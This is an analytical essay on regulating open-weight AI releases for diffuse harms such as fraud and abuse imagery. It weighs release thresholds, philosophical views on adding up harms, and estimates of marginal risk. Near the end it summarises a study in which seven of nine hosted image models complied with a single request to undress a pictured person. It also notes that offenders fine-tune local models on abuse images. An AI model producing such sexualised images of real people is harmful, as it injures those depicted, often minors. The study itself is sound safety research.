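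The safety margin is the distance between a red line, the level of danger DeepSeek will not accept, and the risk that remains after mitigation. Suppose the red line were a model that would let one untrained person in 100 complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, and tests put the actual rate at one in 500. The measured risk would be a fifth of the limit. But if the tests could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true rate might be as high as one in 50, which is over the red line, so the margin would be too small. The margin DeepSeek needs therefore depends on how much it trusts its tests. The company keeps the record internally, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

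DeepSeek's levels also depend on what other developers have done, so a model can drop a level without changing. A model at the global frontier in January might only match the strongest open model by June and fall behind it by December. DeepSeek could then publish the weights at L1, where ITHome reports no requirement for a red-line analysis. This is reasonable if a release matters only for the danger it adds, but less so if others should not have published the stronger models in the meantime.

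Neither rule, as these accounts describe them, weighs how much fraud, harassment or abuse imagery a release might add. A small language model might score well below the best open models but run on a phone and write fluently in a language that other open models handle badly. It could help fraudsters reach millions of people whom they could not convincingly deceive before. Under DeepSeek's policy it would be an L1 model, and it would probably show nothing alarming in biology and hacking tests like those for gpt-oss. Diffuse harm often depends on price, convenience and language, which neither company's comparison is designed to measure. Both rules also leave out the benefits of a release, so they cannot show whether an added danger is worth accepting.

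OpenAI has other ways of dealing with lesser harms, but they suit closed models. When it revised its framework in 2025, it removed manipulation from the risks the framework covers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead handle such risks through its terms of service and by monitoring use of its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also includes monitoring and blocking among its safeguards. Neither works on a downloaded copy of gpt-oss, so a developer that releases open weights has almost no control over a risk if it relies on monitoring users instead of considering that risk when deciding whether to release.

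### Arguments for thresholds and their weaknesses

Supporters of a catastrophic threshold often argue that society could not recover from a catastrophe. A government that fails to stop one kind of fraud can try again, but it might not get a second chance after a pandemic started with a model's help, and nobody can contain a model after its release, as Özcan and colleagues emphasise. This argument supports a bar near OpenAI's level much better than one near California's, because a state can recover from 51 serious injuries or a loss of $1 billion. The argument also assumes that people recover from diffuse harms, but victims often don't, even when society does. Olivia, for example, cannot get back the recordings of her abuse.

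The state has a reason to act before a catastrophe instead of leaving the matter to lawsuits, because the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. A developer with annual revenue of just over $500 million would need almost two years' revenue to cover $1 billion in damage, and hardly any company could pay for a pandemic. Many victims of ordinary fraud also collect nothing, because the police never find the thief. Unlike with a catastrophe, though, insurers or governments could afford to cover much of what these victims lose.

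Rare events can also account for most of the expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose publishing a model creates a 1 percent chance each year of a $300 billion disaster. The expected loss is $3 billion a year, more than three times the $893 million that Americans reported losing in 2025 in complaints that mentioned AI. A regulator who considered only past harms would miss most of the danger.

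The comparison depends on the assumed probability of 1 percent. At 0.1 percent the expected loss falls to $300 million, and at 0.01 percent to $30 million. It equals the $893 million at about 0.3 percent, and nobody has the data to say whether the probability for a real model is higher or lower. Critics therefore complain that catastrophic thresholds let speculation outweigh recorded injuries, and they are partly right. Developers can test what a model can do, and OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That is evidence of a dangerous capability, but the probability of a disaster also depends on how many people would try to cause one and how well defenders would respond, which capability tests don't measure.

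With a threshold, developers know when they must act. A company can work out beforehand whether training a model will take more than 10^26 operations. California's legislature told the officials who review this threshold definition each year to aim for one that outsiders can verify. A rule that applied whenever diffuse harms became too large would give developers much less notice, because the total harm depends on what other people do with the model after its release.

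The cut-offs are arbitrary, however. No moral difference separates the 50th victim from the 51st, and no developer can forecast whether an accident would injure 45 people or 55. Companies can also move their own thresholds. OpenAI used to say it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. Since April 2025, it has been willing to consider releasing a high-risk model with adequate safeguards, and a critical-risk one if a rival has released something similar. An arbitrary threshold can still be useful, as speed limits are arbitrary and save lives. But drivers below the limit must still drive carefully. An arbitrary number is much easier to defend as the point where extra duties begin than as the point below which harm stops mattering.

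Finally, a high threshold limits what regulators can restrict. Almost every general-purpose technology, including email and the telephone, contributes to a great deal of crime. If a large total of moderate harms were enough to justify a restriction, officials could restrict nearly any technology, and an official who disliked a particular developer could always find harms to justify restricting its products. Small developers would be most vulnerable because they can least afford lawyers. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although it acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future.

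Restraining regulators with a catastrophic threshold leaves out people whom offenders are already hurting. A child whose face appears in an abuse-specialised model is not the victim of a mass-casualty event, however many other children are in the same position. Legislators could restrain regulators by other means, such as requiring proof that a restriction works or limiting it to models made for abuse. The state laws leave room for this. The duties in New York's RAISE Act apply in addition to those in other laws, so the $1 billion figure is a threshold for only one set of duties. Anyone who cites such figures to show that only catastrophes can justify withholding weights also needs to argue either that harms below the threshold do not add up to a sufficient reason or that other remedies deal with them better.

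## Whether many moderate harms add up

Suppose, unrealistically, that a regulator knows the effects and risks of two open-weight releases it is considering. Release A will add 20,000 frauds a year at $5,000 each, or $100 million in losses. Release B will add no fraud but will create a 0.1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, so its expected loss is also $100 million a year. A rule that restricts only releases that risk catastrophe could apply to B but not to A. Since the expected losses are equal, the regulator would need a reason other than expected loss to treat the releases differently.

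That reason is hard to find if the disaster causes only financial losses. Suppose it would cost 20 million people $5,000 each in a country of 340 million. Under B, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and each resident would then have a 1 in 17 chance of being a victim, or 1 in 17,000 overall. Under A, 20,000 of the 340 million residents lose $5,000 each year, which is also 1 in 17,000. Each resident therefore faces the same risk from either release, and the only difference is that B's victims would all lose their money at once.

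If the disaster instead killed 10,000 people, and the regulator valued preventing each death at $10 million, the expected loss would still be $100 million a year. But the regulator would now be comparing 20,000 frauds with an average of ten deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether enough small losses can outweigh a death, and about whether harms to different people add up at all.

### Adding every harm

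Full aggregation means adding up all the harms and benefits of each policy, no matter who receives them, and choosing the policy with the best total. Utilitarians reason this way, and so do officials who convert costs and benefits into money. A regulator who values a death at $10 million treats one death as equal to 2,000 frauds of $5,000 each, and so has no reason to prefer A to B.

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) accepts the most uncomfortable consequence of this view, that it is permissible to kill an innocent person if nothing else would relieve a large enough number of mild headaches. He starts from comparisons that most people accept. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but billions of mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and he continues up to mutilation and death. If every step holds, and if "worse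 than" carries over from one step to the next, then enough headaches are worse than a death.

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step or deny that the comparisons carry over from one step to the next. Norcross discusses one such attempt by the philosopher Larry Temkin, who compared pains within a single very long life. Temkin suggested a scale on which two years of torture might score 7, while a hangnail could never score more than 1 however long it lasted. Norcross replies that this scale cannot fit the chain of comparisons. If each pain lasts longer than the one before and is slightly worse overall, the scores must keep rising from 7 and can never fall to 1.

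The main objection to full aggregation is that most people find it monstrous to kill someone to cure headaches. Norcross answers that they already accept something similar. Faster roads mainly offer convenience, and a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, but few people think the government must impose one. He considers and rejects eight possible differences between the cases, including that drivers accept the risk and that nobody intends the deaths. On accepting the risk, for example, he replies that some of the dead are children who had no say in how they travelled.

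The comparison with roads suits fraud better than abuse imagery. Many people who might lose money to a fraudster using an open model also benefit from such models, much as most road users benefit from faster travel. A child whose photographs someone turns into abuse imagery has not accepted any risk for her own convenience.

Norcross also denies that it matters whether anyone can identify the victims. He imagines two condemned prisoners. A computer is set to spare one of them at random just before the execution, but an official unplugs it and both die. Nobody can say which prisoner would have lived, but the official has plainly caused a death. Similarly, a developer cannot dismiss the harm from Release A on the grounds that no fraud victim can show they would have escaped without it.

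Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, extends the argument to risk. He thinks most people would prefer one death to a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people, since about five would die on average. He thinks most would also rather those people ran this risk than all had moderate headaches for a day. These preferences imply that one death is better than five million headaches. This version is closer to what regulators do, because they usually deal with small risks to large populations.

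### Comparing people one at a time

Anti-aggregation is the view that we should not add up harms to different people. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek imagines that he owns a drug that can save either one man, David, or five other people. If all six were strangers to him, he would flip a coin, even if there were fifty people on the other side, because none of them would lose more than one life. He would rescue five valuable objects from a fire before one, because their value to him adds up, but a person's death matters to him because of what that person loses. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he writes. For example, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

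On this view, Release A never causes a loss of $100 million, because nobody loses more than $5,000. The same reasoning undermines catastrophic thresholds, though their supporters might welcome its result for Release A. Nobody who dies in a pandemic loses more than one life. If numbers do not count, a disaster that kills 10,000 people is no worse than an accident that kills one, and a threshold of 50 casualties makes no sense. Anyone who wants to restrict weights because of mass death has to accept that the number of deaths matters in some way.

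Taurek's argument also suits private choices better than public ones, because it concerns people who may do what they like with their own drug and have no special obligations to the others. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) questions Taurek's step from the claim that someone may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life to the claim that a third party may make the same choice. People may be entitled to favour their own arms, but a regulator has no such stake and owes something to everyone affected.

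T. M. Scanlon rejects aggregation with a different example, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Equipment has fallen on a man, Jones, in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and waiting until it ends would not make his injury worse. Scanlon thinks rescuers should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to Jones's suffering. Bertram doubted that most people would share this intuition.

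Under Scanlon's contractualism, people can object to a principle only because of what it means for them as individuals. Contractualists can still let numbers break a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. If she tosses a coin, as she would with one swimmer on each rock, any of the five can object that their own presence made no difference to her choice. The lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the other four claims favor saving the five. With this addition, 10,000 deaths are worse than one, but no number of frauds outweighs a death. This version of contractualism fits much better than Taurek's coin toss with the view that only catastrophes justify withholding weights.

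However, tie-breaking works only when the claims are equal. Derek Parfit imagined a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. If the regulator compares people one at a time, the first person has the strongest complaint, so the million must suffer. Contractualists could treat the two complaints as equal, but they would then be ignoring a day of agony, which is a serious harm. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) describes the same general difficulty. Person-by-person comparison works well when one life is weighed against many headaches, but it does not readily explain why numbers matter when lives are at stake on both sides.

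### Adding only the serious claims

Limited aggregation lets harms add up if each is serious enough to compete with the gravest harm on the other side. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits Frances Kamm with first outlining a version of this view and Alex Voorhoeve with developing it in full. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his version Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they would be without it. The claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims, giving stronger ones more weight, and chooses the option that satisfies the largest total.

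Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by asking what people may do for themselves. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own resources to prevent this instead of saving a stranger's life, but someone about to get a headache may not. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Kamm, however, argues that even paraplegia does not compete with death in every context.

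| View | Can many headaches outweigh one death? | Can many cases of paraplegia outweigh one death? | Can five deaths outweigh one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | yes | yes | yes |
| Person by person, with a coin toss | no | no | no |
| Person by person, with numbers breaking ties | no | no | yes |
| Limited aggregation | no | yes | yes |

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9 percent answered the questions about headaches and paraplegia as in the last row. Another 31.2 percent said that no number of either could outweigh a death, and only 4.1 percent agreed with full aggregation about both. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve acknowledges that they do not represent the public and may not represent philosophers either. Still, the result suggests that a regulator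 who adds up every small nuisance will have trouble persuading people that the total outweighs a life.

The main objection to limited aggregation is that it gives inconsistent answers. Suppose enough cases of abuse imagery outweigh one death, and enough frauds, each costing someone their savings, outweigh those cases, but no number of frauds outweighs a death. The ranking then forms a cycle, so whichever harm the regulator chooses to prevent, one of the others should have come first. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with such cycles fails.

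Another inconsistency can appear when the same harm is added to both sides. Suppose enough sprained ankles outweigh one broken leg, and then add one death to each side. The deaths balance, but the ankles and the leg may now both be too minor to count beside a death, so the reason to prefer one side disappears. Patrick Tomlin examines Voorhoeve's rule in *On Limited Aggregation* and argues that the view violates plausible requirements of consistency. Mann defends the view against him in *The relevance view*. Officials could exploit these inconsistencies by choosing which harms to list, which makes them harder for a regulator to accept than occasional oddities in a rule that mostly works.

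### Abuse imagery, fraud and spam

A victim of abuse imagery plausibly has a claim strong enough to compete with the claims of people facing very grave harms. Few people would blame someone for using their own resources to stop abuse images of themselves from circulating for the rest of their life instead of saving a stranger. If so, the claims of many such victims add up under limited aggregation, even against deaths. A fake image that one classmate made and deleted might not give its victim as strong a claim, so the legal category of abuse imagery does not settle which claims are relevant.

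Whether a fraud loss counts can depend on the victim. A person's claim is stronger when they would otherwise be worse off, so a pensioner's loss of $5,000 may count when a wealthy investor's loss of the same amount does not. A regulator applying limited aggregation would therefore need to know how A's $100 million is distributed among victims, as well as the total.

Under limited aggregation, the two seconds someone spends deleting a spam message cannot compete with a death or with another person's loss of their savings, even if ten million people each lose two seconds. Whether a small harm counts depends on the harm it is weighed against. If a spam filter required only two seconds of work from each sender, the recipients' two seconds would count in full. The time lost to deleting spam can therefore justify measures that impose very small burdens, but not a restriction that takes away someone's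 livelihood.

Release B raises a further problem because nobody knows whether the disaster will happen. If a regulator treats its deaths as certain, they take priority over the frauds however small their probability. Every other remote risk of death would then take priority too, including the risk a driver creates by going to the shops. The regulator could instead discount each claim by its probability. B's ten expected deaths a year give each resident a 1 in 34 million chance of dying, which at $10 million per death is worth about 29 cents. A's 1 in 17,000 chance of losing $5,000 is also worth about 29 cents. Limited aggregation then gives B no priority, although many supporters of limited aggregation would expect it to.

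### The benefits of open models

The same rules apply to the diffuse benefits of open models. Suppose Release A saves each of 20 million users $10 a year, or $200 million in total. With full aggregation, the release is worth permitting because the benefits exceed the $100 million that fraudsters steal. A regulator who compares people one at a time would instead weigh a $5,000 loss against a $10 saving and block the release, even if it had a billion users.

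Limited aggregation probably gives the same answer here as person-by-person comparison. A person who could spare a stranger a $5,000 loss by giving up $10 arguably should. If so, the $10 savings are too small to count against the loss. The same reasoning would have justified stopping the telephone, which brings small conveniences to many people and has helped swindlers ruin a few. Supporters of open weights therefore cannot reject aggregation when discussing fraud and then rely on it when citing millions of satisfied users, nor can supporters of restrictions add up small harms but dismiss small benefits as mere convenience.

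Some benefits of open models are large enough to matter on any view of whether moderate harms add up. A clinic that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company might diagnose a serious illness with a model on its own computers. If withholding the weights would shorten that patient's life by years, the patient's claim has to be weighed against those of fraud victims and of many abuse victims. The harm done by a restriction depends partly on how often this happens.

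A regulator could also avoid blocking the telephone by asking what each person can expect before anyone knows who the victims will be. A resident who uses the model gains $10 from A and has an expected fraud loss of 29 cents, so even people who later lose $5,000 had good reason to accept the release. This defence is much weaker for abuse imagery because offenders do not choose victims at random. A teenage girl faces a greater risk than most people. A survivor such as Olivia already knows that offenders are using her images, so an average across everyone would understate the harm she can expect from the release.

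Philosophers have not settled these disputes. Muñoz (2024) argues in *Each Counts for One* that fifty years of debate have reached a stalemate, with each side arguing that only its own theory treats people as equals. He argues that the principle "each person counts for one" does not show whether larger numbers count for more. A regulator therefore has good reason to look for restrictions that do not depend on one theory. A ban on abuse-specialised models comes closest. If it works, all the views support it, because the victims' injuries are grave and honest users would lose little. The case for restricting a general model to reduce spam depends almost entirely on full aggregation, which would also count every small benefit that the restriction removes.

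### When a total exceeds its parts

The total harm can be greater than the sum of the harms to each victim when separate incidents use up something that other people depend on, such as police time. Suppose a unit can examine 1,000 files a week and receives 900 that show real children. If offenders add 100 convincing synthetic files a week, the unit can still examine everything. If they add 200, the backlog grows by 100 files a week and reaches 5,200 after a year. A new file then waits more than five weeks, and during that time someone may continue to abuse the child it shows.

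In October 2024, Bommasani warned Tech Brew about fakes that delay rescues. He cited an Internet Watch Foundation statistic that the volume of CSAM online had risen about tenfold in about a year, and said that police capacity would not grow tenfold. The foundation's 1 percent share for AI-generated images in 2025 makes it hard to believe that synthetic images had already multiplied the workload by ten. Companies can also overload investigators without any offender generating an image, as Amazon's unusable reports show. Overload is a serious danger if convincing images continue to multiply, but the evidence for it so far is much weaker than the evidence for harm to individual victims.

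With more investigators or better detection tools, police could handle more images before a backlog began. The harm from one more synthetic image therefore depends on police budgets and on how many images other models have already produced, so a regulator cannot calculate it by studying a single release.

Trust in calls and images can break down in a similar way. Suppose grandparents receive urgent calls for money, and believing a genuine call does $500 worth of good while believing a fake one costs $5,000. If 5 percent of the calls are fake, believing them is still worthwhile, because in 1,000 calls the 950 genuine ones do $475,000 worth of good and the 50 fakes cost $250,000. Once fakes exceed about 9 percent, the losses outweigh the good, and sensible grandparents ignore every such call. If 10 percent of 1,000 calls were fake, the fraudsters would get nothing, but 900 relatives in real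 trouble would go without help worth $450,000.

Fraud statistics would miss this loss, because recorded fraud would fall even though people would be worse off than when some calls still deceived them. In the example, grandparents can only believe or ignore a call, but in practice they can also ring back on a known number or agree on a family password. Similarly, a newspaper can check where a photograph came from. These precautions take time, but they prevent most of the damage if enough people adopt them. Lost trust is best counted as a further diffuse harm, with the time spent on precautions included in it.

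### Accumulative risk

Many moderate harms could in theory add up to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI might lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. In the usual, decisive account, an extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies such risks, explicitly reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until one more shock brings it down. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

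She argues that harms interact. A local disturbance spreads through connected systems, such as markets and communications, and grows as other systems act on faulty information. Each disturbance also leaves society less able to correct the next one. Past some threshold, a modest shock causes a sudden failure. Adding up losses would not reveal this risk, because the final shock might be no larger than many that society had survived.

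Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents, and markets crash. People who no longer trust what they see or hear cannot cooperate well enough to recover, and the crisis leads to riots and regional wars.

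The scenario shows how deepfakes could contribute to a catastrophe, but not that they would be enough to cause one. The attack on the power grids would be a disaster even in a healthy society. Lost trust makes recovery harder, but nobody knows by how much. Suppose such an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, society then has a 10 percent chance of failing to recover, and that failure would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, the same as for Release B. If Release A's frauds raised the chance of failure to 11 percent, they would add $10 million, a tenth of what the fraudsters steal directly. To add as much as the thefts, the frauds would have to double the chance of failure to 20 percent, which seems implausible for a single release.

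If a failed recovery cost $10 trillion instead, the same rise of one percentage point would add $1 billion a year, ten times the direct losses from fraud. A regulator could make almost any diffuse harm look catastrophic by assuming a large enough disaster and a slight effect on recovery. Nobody has measured either number for an open-weight release. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for later work and calls for monitoring and simulations to find early warnings. She answers the objection that her account is too complex to test by arguing that society is that complex. That may be true, but it does not help a regulator decide whether one more model brings a threshold closer.

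Critics also object that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that shocks spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered.

Her scenario is not a clear argument for restricting open weights either. Much of the damage in it comes from state surveillance, automated trading and job losses, which companies and governments could cause with closed models. It also includes the concentration of AI in a handful of companies, which open models may reduce. Accumulative risk does not make fraud or abuse imagery catastrophic, but for now it gives regulators a reason to watch for overloaded police and declining trust, which they can treat as harms in their own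 right.

### The precedent of leaded petrol

Governments have restricted products at the source because of small harms to many people, and leaded petrol is one of the clearest cases. From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking, and cars released the lead in their exhaust. Most exposed children did not become visibly ill, but lead can slightly reduce a child's intelligence, and the damage lasts. No family could trace that damage to a particular car. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

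The ban on leaded petrol shows that a government need not wait for a single disaster or an identifiable offender before it restricts a product. It is weaker evidence that many small harms can outweigh larger ones. Suppose unleaded petrol cost a driver an extra $20 a year. Even a slight lifelong loss of intelligence is worse for a child than that expense is for a driver, so someone who rejected adding up harms across people could also support the ban. The ban is therefore not a precedent for the harder case, a restriction that imposes large losses on a few people to spare many others small ones.

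Leaded petrol differs from model weights in other ways too. Every car that burned it released lead, regardless of the driver's intentions, whereas an open model contributes to fraud only if someone decides to use it for that. Refiners could also supply unleaded petrol that did the same job. Developers can filter abuse imagery out of a model's training data, but they cannot easily remove its ability to write persuasive lies while keeping its ability to write persuasive letters. Once petrol stations stopped selling leaded fuel, drivers used up what was left, but people can keep copying weights that a developer has already published.

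The comparison with leaded petrol fits abuse-specialised models better than general ones. Abuse-specialised models also cause harm in ordinary use, and an artist who wants to make lawful images can use a different model. Even for these models, a ban would have to work by making existing copies harder to find and riskier to keep.

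## How much of the harm open weights add

Whatever a regulator thinks about adding up harms, restricting weights can prevent only the harm that releasing them would add. Suppose 10,000 people use a new open image model to make fake nudes in its first year, and 8,000 of them would otherwise have used an older model. The release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what would happen anyway, comes from the other 2,000 people, plus any extra damage the 8,000 do because the new model is faster or more realistic. A regulator who counted all 10,000 would greatly overestimate the benefit of withholding the weights, but dismissing the risk because fake nudes already existed would overlook the 2,000 new offenders.

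The estimate also depends on what the open model is compared with. An image model that anyone can run may add a lot of harm compared with Photoshop, which takes skill. It may add little compared with a closed service that makes the same images on request, and almost nothing compared with an equally good open model that people have already downloaded. Many disputes about marginal risk are about which of these comparisons to use.

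### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how. Their version has six steps, which a scam with a cloned voice can illustrate:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A small gang might clone a grandchild's voice and ask for bail money.
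2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Gangs already make such calls without cloning anyone's voice.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as banks that delay unusual transfers.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst asks whether open models help the gang deceive people it could not deceive before, or get past the bank's checks.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk, for example by agreeing on a family password.
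6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly voice cloning will improve.

The second and third steps stop an analyst from blaming a model for crimes that would have happened anyway or that a bank would have stopped. The fifth matters because a harm that looks large in the month of a release may shrink as people adapt their defences.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot settle whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and covers only risks that someone has already identified. A finding of high marginal risk is therefore a reason to consider restricting a model, but the regulator still has to weigh the drawbacks of restricting it and look for alternatives.

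### The evidence in early 2024

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They argued that none of those six was enough on its own to show that open models increased the risk to society, but did not claim that the studies were wrong.

Hazell (2023) clearly described the threat of spear-phishing, which is phishing with messages written for a particular person. He did not examine whether open models helped such messages get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) discussed how openness might affect voice-cloning scams, but made little direct comparison to closed models or other tools. The added harm from open models was therefore unproven for both kinds of fraud as of February 2024.

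The evidence on abuse imagery was much stronger. In the one complete analysis, Thiel and colleagues (2023) studied child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of it on the forums they examined. They also found that most of the computer-generated material came from the Stable Diffusion family of open models. They explained that watermarks, which mark an image as AI-generated, were hard to enforce because users could switch them off.

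Kapoor and colleagues analysed non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults themselves. People had made fake nudes with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older face-swapping methods. Open image models also let people fine-tune a model on one person, and once somebody had shared the result, people with no technical skill could use it. Users of open models could easily get around safeguards that developers of closed models could enforce. The paper concludes that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII and that plausible defences seemed hard. Some of its 25 authors worked for Hugging Face, Meta and other organisations that host or publish open models, so they had no obvious interest in reaching this conclusion.

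They did not conclude that developers should withhold image models. Many such models ran on a phone or a laptop, and stopping their spread was "generally not feasible". They did think a crackdown on models tailored to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) was feasible and warranted. The case for withholding a model can be weak even when its marginal risk is high, if the harmful ability is already widely available.

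The evidence for catastrophic misuse was weaker at the time. Kapoor and colleagues objected that a study of biological weapons by Gopal and colleagues (2023) had not compared open models with information already on the internet. They also judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. That judgment is now badly out of date. The best closed models have become good at finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

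### American policy since 2024

The US government had to decide what to do about open weights while most of this evidence was missing. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published a study that President Biden had ordered. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring potential risks but not restricting the weights of the systems then available. In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency also rejected a policy of simply accepting or promoting openness. It wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it, act on what they found, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of models in future.

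NTIA admitted that, under this approach, evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after developers had released models with the dangerous capabilities. This is a more serious problem for catastrophes, where the first convincing evidence could be the disaster itself, than for diffuse harms, where a government can learn from one model and act on the next.

The NTIA's study covered only "dual-use foundation models", which Biden's order defined as having, among other features, at least tens of billions of parameters. Image generators that run on a laptop are usually much smaller, so the study is weak support for leaving them unrestricted.

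The Trump administration has not restricted weights either, and its policy on open models has mostly concerned cybersecurity and China. An executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for examining the cybersecurity implications of new models (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. At the same time, officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

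Proposals about Chinese models have been more specific. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. In November 2026 officials were discussing a milder proposal to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, reports that officials had stopped short of restricting Chinese AI companies. None of these proposals is based on an estimate of how much fraud or abuse imagery open models add.

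The government has followed the NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights, but there is less sign of the evidence that monitoring was supposed to produce. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) still calls the evidence on how people use altered open models anecdotal.

### Abuse imagery in 2026

The Internet Watch Foundation reports that open models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who make AI-generated CSAM. Its analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums advise one another against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. Some forums ban members who try to use such services for CSAM. The offenders worry that a company will keep records the police could trace to them. A model on their own computer sends no records to anyone and accepts any prompt, and they can train it further on abuse images.

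This is good evidence of what careful offenders prefer but weaker evidence of how much abuse imagery open models add, because nobody has measured what these offenders would do without open models. Some might risk using a cloud service, and others might give up or return to editing software. But if fear of detection keeps them away from closed services, offenders without access to a new open model would most likely use an older one. Open models as a group may therefore add a great deal of harm even though most individual releases add little.

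A release adds more harm when the model can do something that older models cannot. In early 2024, someone who wanted realistic video could not get it from the many still-image generators in circulation. The jump in AI-generated CSAM videos in 2025 followed the release of better open video models. The Internet Watch Foundation expects offenders to benefit again as open models gain features that first appear in closed ones, which it estimates now takes several months. Withholding a video model might therefore have prevented more harm than withholding another image model, at least until a rival published an equivalent.

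Many people who make fake nudes are less careful than the offenders on these forums and never download a model. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), of the technology watchdog AI Forensics, examined Spaces, Hugging Face pages where anyone can run a model in a web browser, usually for free. They first collected popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent of these showed signs that their creators had added a check on the output, and none checked the prompts or the uploaded pictures.

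The researchers then gave each of the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for the same pose and face, but topless. Seven of the nine models complied with this single, plainly worded request, so their users needed no special skill to get around a safeguard.

To find out what people actually ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up image-editing Spaces of their own that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. They used another language model to sort these and checked some of the results by hand. The proportions are striking:

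| Requests to the researchers' Spaces | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73 percent of all requests | 790 |
| Sought to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83 percent of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeted a minor | 6.7 percent of sexual requests | 53 |

Only 3.6 percent of the requests concerned recognisable people, so most of the targets were not celebrities. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were real people and how many were AI-generated. They also recorded nothing that would identify users, so a few people could have sent many differently worded requests, particularly since everyone received an error. If people who wanted sexual images were more likely to try again, 73 percent overstates their share of users. The researchers consider 73 percent a lower bound on the share of requests to Spaces of this kind, because they did not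 advertise theirs as sexual. The study does not show how common sexual requests are in image editing generally, and it did not run the same test on a closed service.

The study is often relevant to arguments about open weights, but the Spaces it examined run on Hugging Face's servers. The company can check inputs and outputs, as a closed developer can, and its policy already forbids sexual content made without consent. In a letter, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) questioned what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children. If Hugging Face moderated its Spaces, people who cannot run a model themselves would lose an easy tool for making such content, and honest users could still download the weights. Some of the people it turned away would learn to run the same models at home. Only the harm they caused would call for restricting the weights themselves,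 and nobody knows how much of the total that would be.

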